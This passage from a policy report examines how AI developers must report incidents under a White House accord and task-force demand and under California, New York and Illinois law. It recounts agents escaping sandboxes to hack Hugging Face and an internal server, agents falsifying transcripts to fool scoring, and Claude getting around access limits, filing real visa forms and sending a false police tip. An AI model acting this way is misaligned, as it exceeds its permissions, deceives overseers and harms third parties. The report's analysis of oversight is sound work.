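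Andrew Ferguson chairs the FTC and co-chairs the White House's SI Force, so what the commission learns could reach the president's staff quickly, within the limits federal law places on sharing such evidence. But the demands went out three months after Hugging Face contained the attack. Alabama's attorney general had sent his office's subpoena about seven weeks before the demands, and other states had asked OpenAI to preserve its documents.

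### Incidents the developer has missed

A victim with good monitoring can reveal an incident that the developer has not noticed, as Hugging Face did. Outside researchers can too, if the agents leave public traces and the researchers can work out whose agents they are. Government testers can discover dangerous behaviour that a developer has never seen, but only in the tests they run themselves.

Embedded evaluators might catch an incident inside the company, provided they can choose which records to read, but the records themselves may be unreliable. METR and Redwood found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts by making it look as though they had run a different command. The cases found were small experiments, but METR and Redwood could not rule out more sophisticated ones.

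Employees are more useful when a developer has noticed something and kept quiet, or when one team has seen a warning that the rest of the company has not understood. Official inquiries usually start with an incident that is already public, but they can uncover others if officials demand a complete list, because the company then has to review its old records, as Anthropic did in July.

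## Is reporting to the White House now mandatory?

On 9 October 2026 a new White House task force told AI companies that notifying others of incidents and repairing the damage was "not optional". Accounts of the statement mention no law requiring this, and eight days later the task force was still considering mandatory reporting requirements. A developer that ignored the statement would therefore probably not break federal law, but it would anger an administration that had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June.

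The statement came ten days after six technology companies signed an agreement with President Trump on the safety of their models. The companies apparently did not promise in the agreement to tell the government about incidents.

### What the companies signed

Trump and the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the other signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. The text fits on one page, and under it each company is to have four "layers of controls and audits":

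- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
- an internal team that checks these controls and sees that problems are fixed;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

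The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the Accord, and none of the quoted passages mentions notifying a government or a victim. The companies say they will promptly identify and resolve "any issues", but they report to their own directors. If the Accord had existed in July, OpenAI would have broken its promise to keep its models from hacking. It could have kept its other promises by fixing its controls and informing its board, without telling Hugging Face or the US government.

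The role of the external auditor is also vague. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the text sets no technical standards for what an auditor must test and does not identify who will do the work. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that the Accord needs rules for auditors, because those who do the job properly could otherwise lose business to those who don't. He has a commercial interest in such rules, but the concern is reasonable, since a company that chooses its own auditor may prefer one that finds little. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* says this freedom of choice is an advantage because it avoids the usual problems of government licensing.

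Even a strict auditor might not alert the government. An auditor who found a break-in that the company had hidden would report it to the board committee, and the Accord's quoted text contains no instruction for either of them to tell the government.

The Accord has no legal force, according to National Law Review, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise the companies. The signatories say "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) compares it with the voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained from similar companies in 2023.

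The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They could use these meetings to agree on when a developer should tell a victim or an authority about an incident. But Crowell & Moring warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. The companies' lawyers may therefore want to keep the discussions general.

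### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a task force that coordinates federal AI policy. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, who had become Director of National Intelligence two months earlier. According to *Who is Jay Clayton?* (Financial Express, 2026), he is a lawyer who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission and then served as the federal prosecutor for the Southern District of New York.

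The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. Associated Press' *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that they answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. The announced leaders do not include Michael Kratsios or Sean Cairncross, the White House advisers who would have been the more obvious people to call in July.

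STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reported that the SI Force is expected to examine the existing mechanisms for reporting AI-related breaches and hacks, and to consider how the government could respond better "using existing authorities". That wording suggests the White House did not expect the review to lead to a new law.

Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the group's charter calls for addressing AI threats without overregulation that could stifle innovation. Clayton had told CNBC on 30 September that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with harm from AI. Such laws can make a company pay for damage it has caused, but they would not generally require it to tell the White House about an agent that had got into someone's computers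 without damaging anything.

The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do. If the period began with Trump's announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027.

### Visa applications and a murder tip

The SI Force dealt publicly with its first incidents, which involved Anthropic's Claude models, five days after it was created. Anthropic published an account of the incidents on 9 October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

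Most of the cases came from the review of old records that the company had begun in July. It had since widened the search from hacking tests to include tests where staff had deliberately connected Claude to the internet to see how well it handled real tasks. Anthropic looked for incidents as serious as the summer's break-ins and found none, so it went on to look for lesser ones. It sorted these into four kinds:

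- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token;
- using web-address shortening services to avoid limits in the tool with which it retrieved pages.

In one test, Claude was supposed to fill in a practice version of a government form. When it could not use that version, it found the real website and submitted the form there. Anthropic did not name the agency. The State Department separately disclosed that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 applications for nonimmigrant visas, which are for temporary stays in the United States, through a form on its public website. These may be the same episode, but PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm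 this. A spokesman said the department did not process the applications because all 20 were incomplete, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

One of the applications dates from May and the other 19 from August. The New York Times dated all 20 to between May and August 2026, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), so PJ Media is probably mistaken in dating the August applications to 2025.

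On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 came across PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a website where the public can send tips to the Philadelphia police. It filled in the form for an unsolved homicide, writing "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" and leaving the name and contact fields empty. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the model had instructions not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but no explicit instruction against submitting forms. Anthropic said Claude seemed to be producing example content for its task, not trying to mislead anyone.

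The website's spam filter caught the tip before homicide investigators saw it, so this was a near miss for the murder investigation. A more convincing tip might have got through and sent detectives after an innocent person.

The table gives the delays in calendar days. For the visa applications, only the month of the event is known, and the range for the last column assumes that "late September" begins on the 21st.

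| Incident | Event | Discovery | Notice to the agency | Event to notice | Discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 81 | 9 |
| 19 visa applications | August | Late September | 8 October | 38–68 | 8–17 |
| One visa application | May | Late September | 8 October | 130–160 | 8–17 |

The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic was unaware of the tip for 72 of the 81 days, so an earlier telephone call could have shortened the delay by nine days at most. Better monitoring of the test in July could have shortened it by far more.

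Anthropic contacted the SI Force on 9 October, the day the public learned of the incidents, after telling the police and the State Department. Anthropic wrote that it had briefed the White House and notified each agency involved, so it may have spoken to other White House officials earlier. It had discovered the false tip on 28 September, the day before Amodei signed the Accord. The public accounts do not show whether he knew about the tip when he met Trump, and the quoted text of the Accord would not have obliged him to mention it.

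The company said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed in July and September. It withheld the organizations' names partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that the company also cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

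### What the SI Force demanded

The SI Force took a harsher view of the incidents. Its statement, quoted by Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, described them as "the unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems". It relayed Anthropic's assurance that the activity had stopped, then told the whole industry, "This notification and remediation process is not optional."

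The statement called this a critical national security duty, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. Clayton demanded that Anthropic be immediately and completely open with everyone concerned and the public. The SI Force also expected companies to make amends to those affected and cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement, and warned that it would not tolerate late reports or inadequate repairs.

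A company lawyer trying to turn this into a procedure would have had trouble with several points.

| Question | What news accounts of the statement provide |
|---|---|
| Which law requires a report? | None named |
| Which events count? | "Incidents" involving the company's models, with no threshold for harm or failed attempts |
| How soon? | Immediately, without saying whether the time runs from the event or its discovery |
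| Who must receive the report? | Affected parties, and possibly the authorities |
| What must it contain? | No list or form |
| What happens to a company that doesn't report? | No stated penalty |

It is unclear who must be told about an incident, and this matters most for the White House. Ghaffary reports in Bloomberg that officials are requiring companies to "notify affected parties" and address security incidents. PJ Media describes a demand to disclose incidents and cooperate with authorities. When an agent files a form with the State Department, the affected party is a government agency, so the government is told under either account. After a break-in at a private company, the two requirements could differ a great deal. Under Bloomberg's version, OpenAI would have done what the SI Force wanted in July by calling Hugging Face, and the White House might still have heard nothing.

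It is also hard to tell whether Anthropic had met the new standard. It told the police nine days after discovering the tip, before the SI Force issued its statement. Nine days is hardly "immediately", but Anthropic had to work out what its model had done and check for similar cases. A law could deal with this problem by allowing a short first notice followed by a fuller report, but the accounts of the statement mention no such arrangement.

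### Does the statement bind anyone?

A legal duty on private companies has to come from a statute, or from a rule or order with a legal basis, so a White House official cannot create one by announcing it. The Supreme Court applied this principle to the president in 1952, when it stopped Harry Truman from seizing the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. The SI Force would need such a basis too, because Trump's announcement could bring together officials with existing powers but could not give the group new powers over companies.

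News accounts mention no statute, rule or executive order behind the statement. PJ Media and RMF24 both noted the lack of penalties. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, relaying an Anadolu Agency report, added that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

Clayton's remarks on 17 October also suggest no binding requirement existed yet. MeriTalk reported that, in an interview with Lara Trump, he used the visa applications to explain why the SI Force was considering mandatory reporting requirements. It also reported that the group was still developing an incident-reporting process for companies and federal agencies.

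MeriTalk chose the word "considering," but Clayton himself sounded more definite. He said Americans want to know "that we're requiring frontier labs" and others in the industry to address any harm they cause. He may have meant that the government would insist on this with or without a law, as it had just done with Anthropic.

### Laws that could support a duty

The administration could try to turn its demand into a binding requirement, or enforce parts of it, under several existing powers.

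The FTC could use the Accord as evidence against a company that broke its commitments. The Cato Institute notes that public commitments may let the FTC punish developers that break them. For example, if a company told its customers that an independent auditor checked its models but had never hired one, the FTC could argue that this was deceptive. The theory is less useful for incident reports because the companies do not appear to have promised any in the Accord. A company could also protect itself from such a case by promising less in future.

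Federal contracts offer a more direct method. An agency could refuse to buy a model unless the developer agreed to report incidents within a fixed time. The clause would bind only developers that wanted the contract. A clause limited to models supplied to the government would have missed both the visa applications and the police tip, which came from Anthropic's own tests. A clause covering everything the developer ran would have included them, but companies would probably resist it or charge more.

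Computer-crime law is a poor basis for a reporting duty. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization, but it does not generally require them to report the offence. A prosecutor would also have to prove intent by someone at the company, which would be difficult if engineers learned of an agent's actions weeks later. The visa applications may not count as unauthorized access, since they went through a form that anyone could use.

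The statute could still influence what a company does after a first incident, because a developer that discovered a break-in and let the same agents keep running would find it much harder to claim that a second break-in was accidental.

The Defense Production Act has the best precedent because the Biden administration based its reporting rule on it. By the end of January 2024, some developers had started sending the Commerce Department "vital information", including safety test results, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). The department would not say which companies had to comply.

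Biden's order cited a statute, put a department in charge, and specified the models and information it covered. The SI Force's statement seems to do none of these things. A new order could also cover incidents, but Trump would be reviving a method he abandoned on his first day back in office. Industry groups argued in 2024 that government review would slow innovation, and some might well challenge a new order in court.

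### The case for an informal demand

The SI Force made its demand the day Anthropic contacted it. A statute would have taken much longer. Diego Munhoz, a reporter for Punchbowl News, said in KANW's *Trump's AI review order raises questions about federal oversight* (2026) that at the end of July Congress had several proposals for regulating frontier AI but had passed none. By then, agents were getting into other people's systems every few weeks, so officials had a good reason not to wait.

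An informal demand is also easy to change. Officials do not yet know which incidents they most need to hear about, so a detailed rule might soon require reports about the wrong things. The SI Force could ask for everything at first and narrow the request after seeing what it received.

Developers have reasons to comply even if the law does not require it. Munhoz described a worry in the industry that the administration might think badly of companies that declined its voluntary review of new models. The same concern would apply to a company that ignored the SI Force, especially if it wanted government business.

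The June dispute over Anthropic's models shows how much pressure officials can apply. According to *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a Washington Post story carried by The Spokesman-Review, Anthropic had given the administration a list of 111 organizations that would receive early access to its Mythos model. It later disclosed that about 50 more already had access. Two White House officials said the company took days to identify them and that senior officials began to consider export controls as a result. One recipient was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China.

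A person close to Anthropic disputed parts of this account, saying that the company had not withheld the name and that officials had threatened export controls only after Amazon reported a weakness in the newer model. But once the controls were in place, Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to tell the government who had received Mythos, whether or not any law required it to. One official said the administration would lift the controls when Anthropic had accounted for every recipient and strengthened the safeguards on Mythos's public version.

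This kind of pressure works best on a company that officials already suspect. It is less useful for discovering incidents that only the developer knows about, because officials must know something is missing before they can threaten anyone for withholding it.

### The case against

The demand is vague enough that a company could report far too much or too little without clearly disobeying the SI Force. For example, in the last of Anthropic's four categories, Claude used address-shortening services to get around limits in its own page-retrieval tool. A cautious company might report every such case to the White House and overwhelm officials with trivial notices, while another might report none because it decided that nobody outside the company was affected. OpenAI and Anthropic were already investigating tens of thousands of events that could be called incidents, so this choice would greatly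 affect what the government received.

Informal demands also leave officials free to treat companies differently. Personal relations seem to have mattered in June. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic had dismissed Amazon's findings as "not a real issue". A source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the matter. Axios also reported that Anthropic and the Pentagon had fought earlier partly because their negotiators disliked each other, although a White House official called that fight completely unrelated.

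There is no good evidence that the SI Force has singled Anthropic out. OpenAI had told the Census Bureau and the SEC about its agents' activity before the SI Force existed, so it is hard to compare how the two companies have been treated. But if there is no fixed deadline or penalty, the same officials decide whether a report was late and what to do about it. A company on bad terms with them could reasonably expect less patience than one whose executives get on well with the president.

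The most practical objection is that a company may be giving evidence to its own investigator. Ferguson helps to lead the SI Force and also chairs the FTC. On 14 October, five days after the statement, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents. Its inquiry had begun before the SI Force existed, so the demands were probably not a response to Anthropic's report. A company's lawyers would still want to know who could read an incident report and whether the government could use it against the company. A reporting law can include protections, such as keeping reports confidential or limiting their use in enforcement. There are no such protections in the accounts of the SI Force's statement.

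Some ambiguity may suit both sides. The White House can tell voters that reporting is compulsory without imposing a regulation, and companies can cooperate without accepting that they were obliged to. The Cato Institute generally favours the Accord's flexibility but complained that it leaves industry unsure when, how and on what grounds the government may intervene. The SI Force's statement added to that uncertainty.

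### Work on a formal process

On 12 October Kupor, the SI Force's vice chair, said developers must notify the government when problems arise. He also wanted officials to check companies' claims themselves instead of taking the companies' word, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while the government could still verify compliance and take enforcement action. This would address one weakness of the Accord, as long as officials could see the auditors' findings.

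The SI Force first met in mid-October. It set up committees on reporting and response, on protecting critical infrastructure, and on law enforcement and accountability, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, led by David Sacks, is to study AI's risks separately, with help from Nobel laureates.

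Clayton said on 17 October that he wanted a "candid and comprehensive" exchange between companies and the government that did not hold back development. He also said that a developer whose product hacks government or private websites is "responsible" and cannot blame the model for acting independently.

A company can be responsible for an incident without having a duty to report it. The committees could recommend a contact point and a standard form for voluntary reports, which agencies could set up without Congress. To make reporting mandatory, they could ask Trump for an order under the Defense Production Act or ask Congress for a statute with a deadline and penalties. The SI Force's report will make recommendations to the president, so a proposal for mandatory reporting would not bind companies until Trump or Congress acted on it.

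## What must developers report under state law?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to report some incidents, but mostly after somebody has died or been injured. Only California's law was in force in July 2026. An official at the agency that receives reports under that law said the break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold".

All three laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident" and define the term the same way. They differ in how quickly a developer must report, which office receives the report, and how large the penalty can be.

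### Who must report in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the same number President Biden's 2023 order used. The count includes fine-tuning and other later training, so a company can't stay below the threshold by training a model in stages.

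Any company that has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer and must report critical safety incidents. If it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties. The duty to report also covers unreleased models, which matters because a research prototype did most of the hacking in July.

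There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- **Stolen or altered weights:** someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophic harm:** a "catastrophic risk" becomes reality and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** the loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

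A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count towards the $1 billion.

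### What a report contains

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. Suppose a hospital's medicine agent runs on a frontier model and stops obeying its developer while patients are waiting for their doses. Under SB 53, this loss of control does not qualify until someone gets hurt, so the danger to the patients would not trigger the 24-hour deadline unless the agent had also deceived its developer in the way the law describes.

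SB 53 requires only four items in the report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. The developer does not have to name the victim, hand over logs or explain the cause. It may amend the report later but doesn't have to.

Arnold and Llerena list questions about the Hugging Face break-in that such a report probably wouldn't answer. The questions include how long OpenAI took to detect the attack, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and what safeguards it would use before restarting its tests.

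A large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can sue for. For comparison, by October OpenAI was spending about $1 million every two days to review its agents' old tests. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but don't face this penalty.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. The state could therefore learn something about a model long before its release. OpenAI might have had to discuss its research prototype in one of these summaries even if the break-in was not reportable.

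The duty concerns assessments, though, so a summary might not mention a particular event. Arnold and Llerena warn that without minimum legal requirements, a company has an incentive to skip assessments or do them less rigorously. SB 53 partly deals with this by making large developers publish a plan for assessing internal risks, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and fining them if they don't follow it.

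Cal OES must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. Cal OES or the attorney general may forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but the provision that allows this does not mention the summaries.

### The reporting portal

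Developers file through an online portal run by the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which is part of Cal OES. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, the portal accepts incident reports and risk summaries, and submissions are confidential. Members of the public can also report a critical safety incident. Cal OES must review what developers send, but it can choose whether to review a report from the public.

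Someone at Hugging Face could presumably have filed a report through the portal on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced its role. That report would have described an unknown attacker, as Hugging Face's complaint to law enforcement did.

It is not publicly known whether any developer has filed an incident report. On 10 August the California State Assembly held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Cal OES on the agenda (the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026)). The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

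From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. This should show whether developers are reporting anything. If there have been only one or two incidents, the agency may struggle to describe them without revealing which company was involved.

OpenAI may have told California about the break-in anyway. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about it, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. KQED does not name the authorities or say when the company communicated with them.

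### The three kinds of incident that require harm

The Hugging Face break-in does not fit the provision on model weights. Public accounts do not say that the agents took the weights of a frontier model, and nobody was hurt. The requirement of death or injury would also exclude much more serious cases, such as a foreign intelligence service copying the weights of OpenAI's best model, if nobody was killed or hurt as a result.

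SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" more broadly in its employee protections than in its reporting rules. Under the broader definition, the theft of model weights counts if it causes damage to or loss of property, including intangible property.

The break-in comes closer to the definition of catastrophic harm. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, two kinds of conduct the law lists. But the harm was far too small to meet the definition. Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited, and no one was physically injured.

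Most people would probably call the episode a loss of control. OpenAI had not meant its agents to reach the internet, and Hugging Face stopped the attack before OpenAI knew about it. SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", so a company could dispute the term, but OpenAI would not need to, because the provision requires death or bodily injury. Whether a developer has to report a failure can therefore depend on whose computers its agents enter. If the same agents had entered a hospital's network and shut down equipment that a patient needed, OpenAI might have had to report the incident.

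### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

Deception is the only kind of critical safety incident that requires no actual harm, so the deception provision is the most likely to cover the break-in. An incident must meet all three of the provision's requirements.

To meet this condition, the agents must have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote their analysis in July, public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had just used every available means to solve their task. The evidence of deception became stronger in August, when METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had falsified some transcripts, apparently to trick the automatic scoring. OpenAI could still argue that the known falsifications were small experiments, and that its monitoring raised several alerts anyway.

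The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which in context means deceiving the developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so Arnold and Llerena think the break-in arguably meets this part of the definition. KQED reports that SB 53 "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running", but that reads the exception more broadly than its wording supports.

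An earlier case described by KQED shows what the exception is probably for. In April, a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to try to escape from a sealed-off system and send a message once it was out. If the model had deceived Anthropic to escape, the exception would probably have applied, since the researcher had asked for the escape. But Mythos then went beyond the request and found a way to reach the wider internet, which the exception less clearly covers.

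The requirement that the deception demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena consider the break-in too remote from an event that could injure many people or destroy a billion dollars' worth of property. They point out that most improvements in a model's abilities make its actions potentially more harmful, so greater hacking skill alone can hardly satisfy the requirement.

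There is a reasonable argument that an incident can be reportable even if it causes little damage itself, because the legal test is whether the risk of a catastrophe has increased. About 700 agents got around the barriers meant to isolate them and joined an attack on a real company, which is at least some evidence that a worse attack could happen. But a company that reported an incident on this ground would have to explain in writing why its model had become more likely to contribute to a disaster, and few company lawyers would volunteer that explanation if the law allowed another reading.

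### What officials and lawyers have concluded

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that the break-in fell below the threshold. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules.

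Arnold and Llerena are more cautious. They conclude that the law "arguably" does not apply and that each part of the deception provision is uncertain.

Their caution seems justified. Snow testified more than two weeks before METR and Redwood published their evidence of falsified transcripts, so he may not have known about it. Only the attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue for the penalty, and Snow's view doesn't bind him. Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack. OpenAI probably had no duty to report the break-in, because the link to a catastrophe is weak, but this is less certain than Snow suggested.

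Mission Local also reports that SB 53 did not cover the later incidents at Anthropic and Meta or the hijacking of the German website. KQED notes that California does require hacked companies to disclose data breaches. Hugging Face, the victim, may therefore have been more likely than OpenAI to have a reporting duty under state law.

### When a report would have been due

If the break-in did count, OpenAI would have had to report it to California by 4 August, because it concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. By that deadline, the company's public announcement would have been two weeks old, and the state would have received four short items on an event it could already read about in much more detail.

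The deadline could have been earlier if the deception itself counted as the incident. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server. The table shows when reports would have been due if either event had met the definition. It includes New York and Illinois for comparison, although their laws were not yet in force.

| Event | OpenAI learned of it | California (15 days) | New York and Illinois (72 hours) |
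|---|---|---|---|
| Agents took over an internal server | 5 July | 20 July | 8 July |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | 20 July | 4 August | 23 July |

A report on 8 July would have reached a state office the day before the agents' first action in Hugging Face's timeline. A shorter deadline is therefore much more useful if the law also covers events inside the developer's own systems. Even the 72-hour deadline for reporting the break-in would have fallen after OpenAI's announcement.

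### New York narrowed its law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally defined reportable incidents more broadly, and would have been more likely to cover the events of July. According to Mondaq, that version required developers to report any event suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting autonomously without a user's request. Other examples, according to National Law Review, were a critical failure of technical or administrative controls and the unauthorized use of a frontier model.

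Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to change it. In her memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), she described the changes as "certain clarifications". On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendment, which aligned some key definitions with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). One of these is the definition of a critical safety incident, which has the same requirements of death, injury or catastrophic risk as California's.

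The amendment also postponed the law. According to the last sections of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the original would have taken effect in March 2026, 90 days after becoming law, and the amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

If New York had not amended its original law, OpenAI might have had to report by 8 July that agents had taken over its internal server. The agents acted on their own, and the controls meant to stop them evidently failed. OpenAI could still have argued that the event did not suggest the model could cause critical harm, but it would not have had to consider whether anyone was injured or whether the agents had deceived it. The report would have gone to the state's attorney general and its homeland security division.

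### What New York will require from 2027

Under the amended law, developers will report to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Hochul's memo had described a deadline of 72 hours after a developer determined that an incident had occurred, which would have let a company postpone the deadline by taking longer to reach that conclusion. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), sets the deadline at 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. It doesn't specify which applies, but the second would mean little if a company could always wait for the first.

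The contents of a report and the 24-hour rule for imminent danger are the same as in California.

The result would probably be the same on the Hugging Face facts. The three provisions that require harm would not apply, and the one on deception would leave the same doubt about catastrophic risk. New York's act also covers only models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, which could exclude more of the case. GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available from 9 July, so it would presumably be covered. The unreleased research model behind most of the attack might not be covered if no staff or computers in New York were involved in developing or running it.

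A large developer will also have to register by filing a disclosure statement with the new office and renewing it every two years. The statement lists the developer's owners, its addresses and three people whom officials can contact, for example about an incident reported in the news. Registered companies share the cost of running the office. A developer can be fined $1,000 a day for operating without a current statement, and up to $1 million for a first failure to report an incident and $3 million for each later violation.

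### Illinois requires both reports and audits

Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to report incidents. It was also the first state law to require independent audits of these developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, three days before the agents' first action in Hugging Face's timeline.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses California's definition. A developer must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The break-in at Hugging Face would raise the same doubts under this law as in the other two states.

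Incident reporting under Illinois's frontier AI safety law should begin when the act takes effect, because the act gives no separate date for it. Morrison Foerster gives the effective date as 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) could be read as saying that incident reports begin in 2028, but the act attaches that date to the audits and the developers' published safety plans.

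| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Receiving office | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
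| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| First summary of incidents | From 2027 | From 2028 | By 2029 |
| Maximum penalty for not reporting | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Audits could reveal incidents that a developer has overlooked. From 2028, an outside auditor must examine each large developer every year, with access to all the material the auditor reasonably needs. The audit covers the law's section on safety plans, not its section on incident reports. But each plan must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail.

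In the Hugging Face case, METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or how well it investigated. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Mission Local that their report barely discussed "OpenAI's organizational failures". An auditor under Illinois law would have to cover internal controls, though the developer may redact the version of the audit report it publishes and sends to the state.

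### A federal report could count instead

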